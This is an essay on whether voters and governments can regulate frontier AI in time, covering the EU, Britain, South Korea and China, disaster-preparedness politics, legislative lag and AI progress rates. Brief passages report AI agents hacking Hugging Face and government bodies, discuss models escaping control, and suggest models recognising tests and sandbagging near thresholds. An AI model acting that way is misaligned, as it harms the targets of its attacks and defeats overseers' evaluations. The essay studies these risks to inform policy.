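Companies were the most visible group asking for a delay. In July 2025 more than 40 chief executives, including those of Airbus and the French AI company Mistral, called for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman ruled out a pause that week, but in November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. Some national leaders had also asked for a pause, and the Trump administration was pressing the EU to loosen its digital rules. Raposo notes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Omnibus was presented in terms of simplification and competitiveness, echoing an earlier report by Mario Draghi,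 a former head of the European Central Bank. The Council gave its final approval at the end of June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

The delay also had a practical reason. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard came out in October 2026. Holding a hospital supplier to a rule before anyone had spelled it out would have done little for safety.

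Public opinion explains neither the Act nor its delay very well. In the Commission's Eurobarometer surveys, 88% of Europeans said in 2017 that robots and AI needed careful management, and 84% said much the same about AI at work in 2024. The wording changed, so the small drop means little. Most people in the 2024 survey also viewed AI at work positively, which suggests little demand for a crackdown, but there is no sign that support for rules had fallen by the time the Commission proposed the delay. The 2024 European election did move the Parliament to the right, which made a delay easier to pass, so voters may have changed AI policy while voting on other issues, as in the American midterms.

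The chief executives also wanted a pause for general-purpose models but didn't get one. This may be because the high-risk rules apply to thousands of European banks, employers and manufacturers, while the rules for frontier models mostly apply to a few American companies. Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, calls the changes more cosmetic than real.

The new bans had a more obvious link to public anger. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes them as covering fake intimate images made without consent and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. In early 2026, users of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexualized pictures of real women, which caused a loud outcry in many countries. Legislators who were delaying other parts of the Act added these bans within months.

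### Britain's missing bill

In July 2024 the Labour Party won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons with about a third of the vote. Its manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the government made a similar commitment in that month's King's Speech, which sets out its plans for new laws. Governments keep election promises more often than many people think. Robert Thomson, Terry Royed and colleagues (2017) checked more than 20,000 pledges in 12 countries for *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* and found that single-party governments like Britain's were the most likely to keep theirs.

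Legislation on AI safety is overdue. The government had introduced none by mid-October 2026, according to *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026). It had given itself powers to make some AI safety rules, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them.

The British government's reasons for not introducing an AI bill have changed with the minister. In January 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, wanted to "test and understand AI before we regulate it". That December his technology secretary ruled out a "big all-encompassing bill", though Labour's manifesto had promised a narrow one. In 2026 Andy Burnham replaced Starmer without a general election and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in the cabinet. Narayan told an audience at Labour's conference that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because copyright law made it illegal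 to train a frontier model there, and that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) said Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but the law doesn't forbid training as such.

Parliament challenged the government that autumn. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan in a letter titled *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026) whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough. She also objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing a public research agency. Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new law and an oversight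 body with enforcement powers, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026). In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps, including that the government had no legal right to examine a model before release, no rule making companies report incidents, and no power to stop a dangerous release. Labour MPs hold most of the seats on that committee, so the criticism came largely from the governing party.

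The government had already offered part of this before the November report came out. In a speech on October 12, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). Days later the government proposed a new clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). If Parliament passes it, the clause could close the first of those gaps, although officials could choose not to use the power to inspect, as with the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress. On December 6, however, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a frontier AI law. He said independent testing before release should not be a legal duty, even though the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had just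 called for such testing to become normal (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

British voters seem to want the law to require AI safety testing. In late 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that argues for stronger AI rules, polled 1,928 UK adults. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 82% backed mandatory safety testing and 89% agreed that companies should wait until AI products are proved safe, even if this slows things down. Some of that support reflects people's habit of agreeing with survey statements, but the habit can't explain why only 38% agreed that keeping up with other countries was important even if it meant lighter rules. In the institute's survey with the Alan Turing Institute, 72% said laws would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier (Ada Lovelace Institute,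 2025, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*). NatCen, which runs the British Social Attitudes survey, found that support for regulation was broadly similar across the political spectrum.

These polls reach legislators. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026) records a speaker in the House of Lords demanding an AI bill and quoting the institute's view that the government was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". But people can want a law without basing their vote on it. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that 7 in 10 were worried about AI's economic effects, so many of the Britons who vote on AI may be thinking about jobs. The next general election isn't due until 2029.

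### Would a British law cost Britain its access to AI?

Reynolds fears that companies would stop offering their best models in Britain if it regulated them. His argument applies to every country that uses frontier AI without building much of it. Officials also worry that if Britain created a new regulator, the AI Security Institute could lose the early access to American models that it has through voluntary agreements.

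Evidence from the EU suggests that the fear of companies leaving over AI regulation is exaggerated. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept selling there after the rules for general-purpose models took effect, although Apple and Meta have held back or delayed some AI features in Europe. But the EU has about 450 million people and Britain about 70 million, so a company would lose less by leaving Britain.

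The second fear is better founded, but staying without a law may not help. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays reports that the White House had blocked British officials from testing advanced American models, although Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, and then reversed the decision. Reynolds could reply that this shows how fragile the arrangement is. It also means that a decision in Washington can cut off one of the British government's best sources of information about AI, whatever British voters want.

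Nobody seems to have asked the public about this tradeoff directly. In Parker's poll, fewer than a quarter of respondents disagreed that the government should put British AI companies first, even if that meant going without more powerful foreign products, though people might feel differently about losing a chatbot they use every day.

Britain has none of the obstacles that usually explain inaction in Congress, but so far it has not passed a frontier AI law either. This makes explanations based on American institutions less convincing. Low public concern about the issue and dependence on AI companies can stop such a law even where a government has the votes to pass it.

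### South Korea's two AI laws

On December 26, 2024, South Korea's National Assembly passed two bills about AI, and the public influenced one far more than the other.

The first was the AI Basic Act, a general law that combined 19 earlier bills. It passed by 260 votes to 1, less than two weeks after the Assembly had impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law, when few Koreans were probably following technology policy. Civic groups had asked for bans on the most dangerous uses, like those in the EU, but the law did not include them. It took effect in January 2026 with a maximum fine of 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government said it would impose no fines for at least a year. Safety duties for the most powerful models apply above a computing-power threshold that officials set by decree. When the law took effect, the science ministry said no model anywhere yet met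 the criteria.

The second bill was meant to remove AI textbooks' status as official textbooks, so that schools would not have to use them. The education ministry planned to bring the books into classrooms in March 2025, but many parents worried about screen time, and teachers' unions objected too. More than 50,000 people signed a petition to postpone the plan, enough to send the petition to an Assembly committee. The acting president vetoed the bill in January 2025, but the ministry made the books optional for that year. After Lee Jae-myung won the presidency in June, the Assembly passed the change again and it became law.

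That is decent evidence of public influence, since the objections came first and the petition asked for something specific. But Lee's party also had its own reasons to dismantle one of Yoon's favorite projects, and the parents' objections may mainly have given it an opportunity to do so. Parents also had an advantage over people worried about frontier models, because they could see the tablets at home, while the threshold in the decree affects nothing they will notice.

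### China without elections

Chinese citizens can't vote out the national government, but officials still respond to some complaints. Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu tested this in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016) by asking more than 2,000 county governments for help with welfare payments. About a third replied to a plain request. The share rose by 8 to 10 percentage points when the writer threatened to organize a protest or to report the county to its superiors. Professing loyalty to the Communist Party made no clear difference.

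Complaints have also affected AI rules. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery apps' algorithms gave riders so little time that they ran red lights and drove against traffic. The article spread widely, and rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 included a duty to protect workers' pay and rest. Companies and academics can influence rules less publicly. In April 2023 China's internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI that would have made developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data. After a month of comments, the final version required only effective measures to improve data quality. It also exempted systems that companies had not yet offered to the public, even though a frontier model might first escape its developer's control at that stage.

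Concern about such models has reached policy mostly through scientists and officials. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

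Officials and companies read *Qiushi* for signs of what the leadership wants, so an essay in it may prompt action sooner than a poll would in Washington. The essay could also be aimed partly at foreign readers, since its subject is global governance. Either way, it is poor evidence of what the Chinese public thinks. In the seven-country experiment, Chinese respondents had no clear preference for safety over innovation, though they may have answered cautiously, since criticism can be risky in China.

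If China's leaders changed their minds about the danger, the public would have no way to hold them to their earlier position. The ruling party could publish a warning one year and drop the subject the next, and no rival party would campaign on the change. Censors also limit how widely complaints spread. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in a 2013 study that censors tolerated a good deal of criticism of the government but removed posts that might bring people together to act. A story about underpaid riders got through, but censors might block a report that a leading Chinese laboratory had lost control of a model, and ordinary people would then not know there was a problem.

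### People with no vote where frontier AI is built

About 245 million people, roughly 3% of the world's population, were eligible to vote in the 2024 US presidential election. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, but around 6.5 billion people live in neither country. A few of them have some claim on a local developer, such as Londoners, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though its parent company is American.

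AI from American companies can harm people who can't vote in American elections. Breese describes reports that AI agents from American companies had attacked government bodies in Australia and Canada as well as the United States. An Australian whose health agency is hacked this way can vote against her own government, but not against the US government, which decides whether the developer must test its agents. Openly released models spread even more easily, because anyone can copy them and the developer can't recall them. A pathogen designed with AI's help would spread across borders on its own.

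Governments outside the United States can act for their people by setting conditions on what AI companies sell there. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, argues that Parliament can do this for AI sold in Britain. This works better for regulating products than for regulating training. When the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London for copying its pictures, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. A British court would have even less power over a model that is dangerous while still inside a laboratory in California.

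Several smaller countries also control supplies that AI developers can't do without. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and two South Korean companies make much of the memory used with them. Their governments could in principle demand safety rules in return for supplies. So far the Netherlands has used its control mainly to restrict sales to China, under American pressure, and a country that depends on the United States for its defense would be reluctant to threaten American companies.

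Diplomacy is less expensive but also less promising. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants it to produce a global code on AI. The Commons business committee is gathering evidence for a convention on AI safety. Most countries take no part in meetings like these. In 2024, a United Nations advisory body examined seven international efforts to govern AI outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mainly in the global South, had taken part in none of them.

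## Can voters act in time against a danger that has not yet struck?

Rules for frontier AI have to prevent disasters that nobody has experienced yet. Voters are badly placed to demand such rules. They seldom credit politicians for preventing a disaster, and companies may build much more dangerous systems before public alarm leads to an enforced law.

### Votes for relief, but not for preparation

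Natural disasters offer the best evidence on whether voters reward prevention, because governments spend money both before and after them. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra compared federal disaster spending in about 3,100 American counties with the results there in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The spending included relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood barriers and earthquake plans. The study measured changes within each county and controlled for national swings.

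When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person over the three years before an election, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there, or an estimated one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Healy and Malhotra detected no gain in votes from preparedness spending, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out a gain as large as the one from relief.

A dollar spent on preparedness nevertheless prevented about $7 of damage within a single election cycle, and about $15 including later years. Yet the government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness, compared with $3.05 billion on relief. An additional dollar would probably prevent less damage than the average one, because agencies tend to do the most urgent projects first, but the return could fall a long way and preparedness would still be worthwhile.

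Some of the link between relief and votes may exist because votes affected relief, since counties that had backed the president's party received more of it. The study controls for each county's previous vote, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

Short-sightedness doesn't fully explain how voters responded, because spending in the year before an election won no more support than earlier spending did. Voters also rewarded relief only when it was paid to individuals, and not when it was collective help such as clearing debris. Part of the explanation may therefore be that people reward direct payments. That would be a problem for AI safety policy, because testing a frontier model protects everyone slightly but pays nobody directly.

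*Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, the 2035 Initiative's summary of work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, is more encouraging. It concludes that legislators underestimate public interest in preparedness. Both findings can be true, since a person can value flood barriers and still vote on something else, as most supporters of AI rules do. Voters may also have a sensible reason not to reward prevention. Sean Gailmard and John Patty showed with a formal model in *Preventing Prevention* (2019) that people who can't tell whether a preventive project works may do better to reward relief. This applies more to AI than to floods, because engineers know fairly well what a levee does, but nobody knows how much a given model test improves safety.

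Prevention might win votes if people can see it. In the late 1990s the federal program Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters, and involved local businesses and residents in the work. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democratic share of the vote rose 1.9 percentage points more in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the chosen communities may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration canceled the program in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle, where the program had reportedly helped limit the damage.

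### Tracing a harm to a vote

The political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that voters punish a legislator only for harms they can trace to her. To do that, they have to notice the harm, connect it to a government action, and identify her part in that action.

Suppose an AI agent disables a hospital's computers in 2029, two years after Congress exempted such agents from testing. Patients would notice the failure, and a few specialists might connect it with the exemption. But if a committee had added the exemption without a recorded vote, nobody could say which members to blame. Legislators can deliberately make their responsibility hard to trace by burying a provision in a large bill or leaving the decision to an agency. Even legislators can miss a provision in a large bill, as Marjorie Taylor Greene did when she voted for the moratorium on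 state AI laws without knowing it was there.

Inaction is even harder to trace, because a bill that never reaches the floor leaves no votes to examine. Legislators also have trouble getting credit for prevention. *Credit Claiming and Accountability* (2025) notes that legislators have to publicize their achievements because most people can't trace a policy back to them. A legislator whose law stopped a disaster has no evidence that the disaster would have happened without it.

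Arnold's claim is prominent, but *The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives* points out that researchers have rarely tested it. Hamel's *Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects* provides one good test by comparing two New Deal jobs programs from the 1930s. The Works Progress Administration hired and paid workers itself, while the Public Works Administration subsidized private employers. The first won votes for the Democrats and the second had no clear effect, as Arnold would predict. Because both programs provided jobs, the result concerns credit for benefits more than blame for harms.

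Arnold's view holds up reasonably well, although some evidence suggests that voters punish politicians even for harms they can't trace to anything the politicians did. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels found that Woodrow Wilson lost votes in New Jersey beach towns in 1916 after a series of shark attacks, which no president could have prevented. But Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall later examined fatal shark attacks across American history and found little sign of a general effect. In the disaster data, too, damage by itself had no clear effect on the president's vote. Arnold's view implies that members of Congress who block AI safety rules run little risk unless someone documents what they did.

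### Do accidents do the work instead?

A disaster can prompt action by making a danger obvious. In January 2005, experts called the levees in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. The following year, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control. Support was 67% in Los Angeles County, even though most of the spending would protect other areas.

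But attention to an accident fades quickly. In late 2006, after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there called flood protection their top concern. The second question was stricter, so the figures make the fall look larger than it was, but a real decline seems likely. Hurricane Betsy had led the government to start improving the city's defenses in 1965. The government moved the completion date from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still unfinished when Katrina struck in 2005.

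The engineer Jens Rasmussen argued in a 1997 paper that how far a society can rely on learning from accidents depends on their size. Factories can learn from statistics on many small injuries, and aircraft makers can change a design after each crash. For hazards such as a nuclear meltdown, where even one accident may be too many, operators have to work out in advance what could go wrong. Frontier AI has had some smaller accidents, such as when agents hacked Hugging Face, but the outcomes its critics fear most are in the same category as a meltdown.

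### Austria and Germany

Voters can act before an accident, as Austrians did on nuclear power. On November 5, 1978, Austria held a referendum on whether to start up a newly built nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube. Austrians voted no by 50.5% to 49.5%, a margin of about 30,000 votes. Parliament then banned nuclear power, and the plant never ran. The accident at Three Mile Island happened almost five months after the vote.

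Austria's example is less encouraging than it looks. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who supported the plant, had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some conservatives probably voted against it to hurt him. The margin was so small that their votes could have decided the result. The decision was also unusually simple, since voters faced one question about one building and anyone could check afterward that it stayed closed. Nobody can know whether keeping the plant closed prevented an accident, and German reactors of the same design ran for decades without a major one.

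The nearest equivalents in AI are the local votes on data centers, where voters can also see for themselves whether the result is being followed. A testing law, by contrast, needs inspectors, standards and a budget year after year. An Austrian-style vote could stop a particular AI project before any disaster, but only if a government or a petition put the project on a ballot while there was still time to stop it.

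Germany's government reversed its support for nuclear power only after an accident in another country. In autumn 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the working lives of the country's reactors, although most Germans opposed this. The meltdowns at Fukushima, in Japan, began on March 11, 2011. Within days Merkel ordered the oldest reactors shut down for three months. On March 27 her party lost Baden-Württemberg, a state it had governed for 58 years, to a coalition led by the Greens. On June 30 the federal parliament voted 513 to 79 to end nuclear power by 2022, and the last reactors closed in April 2023.

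The Fukushima disaster in March 2011 led Germany to abandon its pro-nuclear policy, although German reactors had become no more dangerous. The policy was already unpopular, and Germany had a strong antinuclear party and an earlier phase-out law to copy. In the United States, a large majority of the public supports AI regulation and several bills have been drafted, but no party is built around the issue. An AI disaster in another country might still lead Congress to pass one of those bills, especially if Americans used the same models.

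Acting after an accident also risks doing the wrong thing. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the phase-out cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution, because coal plants and imports replaced much of the lost electricity. Supporters reply that the phase-out also removed a small chance of an enormous accident and the problem of new waste. Who is right depends on how likely that accident was, which is especially hard for people to judge just after seeing one on television.

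Germans could learn from Fukushima because it happened in Japan and left their own government intact. Some of the harms that AI researchers fear would leave nobody able to correct the mistake afterwards. Extinction is the clearest example, but an AI-designed pandemic that killed a large share of the population could also destroy the institutions that would pass new safety laws. Smaller accidents could warn voters beforehand, but only if they share causes with the large one. If an agent leaves its test environment and hacks a company, that is a useful warning if a more capable agent would escape in the same way. But a series of mild escapes could just as easily persuade people that escapes do little harm.

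### From event to enforcement

When a warning does come in time, voters need several steps to turn it into an enforced law. The table gives estimates of how many months each step would take for an American law on frontier AI.

| Step | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event to public opinion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opinion to the next election | 0 | 12 | 24 |
| Election to the new legislature | 0 | 2 | 2 |
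| New legislature to a signed law | 4 | 12 | 39 |
| Signed law to enforcement | 3 | 12 | 24 |
| Total | 8 | 39 | 90 |

In the fast case, frightened politicians pass a law without waiting for an election, about as quickly as Germany did in 2011, and it takes effect three months later, as California's SB 53 did. In the middle case, the event falls halfway between two congressional elections, a bill then takes a year, and companies get another year to prepare, as under New York's RAISE Act. In the slow case, the event comes just after an election, and the law follows the EU AI Act's timetable. That act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force, and it was another two years before makers of general-purpose models could face fines.

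Even the slow case assumes that a law passes. It also assumes that the public hears about the event within a month, which may not happen if a model escapes inside a company.

### How far AI moves between elections

The evaluator METR publishes one of the best-known measures of AI progress, the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long skilled people need for each of more than a hundred software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model should succeed half the time. METR (2026) calculated in January that the time horizon had doubled every 197 days over the whole series and every 131 days since 2023.

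At the more recent pace, the time horizon doubles every 131 days, or about 5.6 times in the two years between congressional elections. It would therefore grow about 48-fold (2^5.6) from one election to the next. If models could handle one-hour tasks at the first election, their successors at the second would handle 48-hour tasks, which are more than a week's work for a person.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 8 months | In 2 years | In 39 months | Growth in 2 years |
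|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 days (twice the recent pace) | 3.7 | 11.2 | 18.2 | Over 2,000 times |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 1.9 | 5.6 | 9.1 | 48 times |
| 197 days (whole series) | 1.2 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 13 times |
| 365 days (a much slower pace) | 0.7 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 4 times |

Two studies give good reason to consider a pace faster than January's. In April, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November METR studied Anthropic and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's estimate uses a different measure, so the first row of the table shows only what would follow if time horizons had sped up by the same amount.

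*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that AI progress is slower. By Naam's reconstruction, METR's measure of the length of tasks at which models succeed 80% of the time would have stood at 26.7 hours on September 1, 2026. That is 133 times what OpenAI found for real work inside the company, which implies an OpenAI figure of about 12 minutes. Real work is messier than a benchmark, and a constant gap between the two would not change the number of doublings. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts had predicted.

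METR warned in May that its time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The growth rate of the time horizon is more certain than its level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

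A model that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous, and some risks may not depend on task length at all. Still, on the middle path from event to enforcement, task length doubles three times in the slowest row and nine times in the row based on models since 2023. A law that specifies exactly what companies must test for would probably be out of date before an inspector used it, unless someone could revise it in the meantime.

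### Too late, then too much

A controller with old information acts too late when a danger keeps growing. If the strictness needed doubles every round, and the government always sets the rules that would have been right two rounds earlier, its rules will always be a quarter as strict as they should be, however faithfully it follows the voters.

If the danger holds steady, the same delay can make government overcorrect. In the next example, the right strictness stays at 50 points and the rules start at 10. Each round, government changes the rules by half the gap voters complain about, but voters are reacting to the rules of two rounds ago.

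| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictness of the rules | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 70 | 55 | 40 | 30 | 27.5 |

The rules reach the right strictness, 50, in round 2, but government is still answering complaints from when they were weak, so it keeps tightening them to 80. Then complaints that the rules are too strict arrive, and government loosens them to below 30. If it closed a quarter of the gap each time instead of half, strictness would peak at about 56, but the rules would take five rounds to reach 50 instead of two. Engineers usually accept slower correction when signals arrive late. With a danger that doubles every few months, the extra rounds could be very harmful.

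Overcorrection requires a strong response, so in ordinary years AI policy is more likely to come too late than to go too far. After a frightening accident, though, Congress might write strict rules for the kind of system that caused it just as companies are replacing that system.

### Letting an agency act

A legislature can skip the election, the change of legislature and the bill, which together take 26 months on the middle path, by giving an agency power to write rules. But when the US Government Accountability Office examined 16 federal rules in 2009, it found that agencies took about four years on average to complete one, so an ordinary rule on frontier AI might arrive later than a law. Emergency powers save much more time because they let an agency act in days.

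The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a regulator with expertise, the power to act and a forecast of the danger may still wait for another accident. After one of these aircraft crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that without a fix there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software. A second one crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, and the FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after China and the EU had already done so. The FAA had also left much of the work of certifying the plane to Boeing's own employees.

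The argument for shielding experts from electoral pressure is that if preparedness wins no votes, officials who don't need votes may do more of it. Central banks are the usual model. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no clear loss of growth. Adam Posen argued, however, that a financial industry opposed to inflation might explain both the independence and the low inflation.

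A central bank has a published inflation target, and shoppers can tell roughly whether the bank is meeting it. An AI safety agency has no such target. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, the public can't tell whether the agency did well, was lucky, or banned useful products for nothing. In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued that legislatures should hand a task to independent officials only when society has settled what it wants and can monitor the results. Mandatory testing of frontier models comes fairly close to meeting the first condition because majorities firmly support it. A pause in AI development doesn't meet it, because opinion depends so much on the alternative, so elected politicians should probably make that decision themselves.

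Experts insulated from political pressure still need money, which usually comes from politicians. Politicians get no votes for providing it and may cut it, as Ontario's did before the Walkerton water contamination. An agency can instead charge fees to the industry it regulates, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for most of its budget, but this gives it a reason to want the industry to thrive. Fixed terms protect US officials less than they used to. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission before their terms ended.

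### Thresholds, expiry dates and citizens' panels

Legislators can also decide in advance what will happen when AI reaches a set level. A law might require outside testing of every model that passes a certain score, or let officials halt training if a model helps build its successor without human involvement. Such a trigger could save almost all of the 39 months, apart from the time needed to measure the model. Voters keep more control than they do with an agency, because their representatives debate the rule in public before anyone knows which company it will affect first.

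The trigger's weak point is its measure. ErnestScribbler found that one plausible kind of error would move every time horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, the trigger would go off about five months early or late, which is small next to three years of legislation. Picking the wrong measure would cause a larger error. Comparing the same models, Naam puts benchmark estimates at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure, a gap of five doublings or about 22 months. Companies would also have a reason to keep scores just under the threshold, and models that recognize a test may do this without being asked.

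A later legislature can also change the trigger. In 1985 Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which promised automatic spending cuts whenever the federal deficit exceeded yearly targets. When the targets became painful to meet, Congress relaxed them in 1987 and replaced the system in 1990. Legislators could do the same to a trigger that would stop a popular AI product, but they would at least have to vote for the change in public, which would make any later harm easier to trace to them.

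Expiry dates are mainly useful against overcorrection, though they may also help the first law pass sooner if opponents accept a temporary law more readily. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and set 16 of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006, so an expiry date makes Congress reconsider a law but doesn't ensure that it will change its position. AI laws would also need to expire quickly to keep up with the technology. At 131 days per doubling, a law would need renewing about every 17 months to stay within four doublings of the systems it was written for. Voters would lose little accountability, since each renewal gives them another congressional vote to judge, but each one also gives industry lobbyists another chance to influence the law and risks a lapse if Congress deadlocks.

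A standing citizens' panel could shorten the wait between an event and a considered public view. The German-speaking community of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019. Its 24 members serve for 18 months and choose subjects for panels of residents drawn by lot. The regional parliament must respond to each panel's recommendations and explain any refusal. A similar body for AI could meet within weeks of a serious incident. On the middle path, it might save the 14 months between the first public alarm and a new legislature, but only if sitting legislators acted on its advice. It would not speed up the law or its enforcement.

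Voters can't remove a panel, and a company could win over a few dozen people more easily than an electorate. Members would also depend on experts for most of what they knew about frontier models, and many of those experts work for the companies. A panel that could only demand a recorded vote in the legislature within a month would be safer than one that made decisions, because elected politicians would keep the final say and voters could see how each of them voted before the next election.
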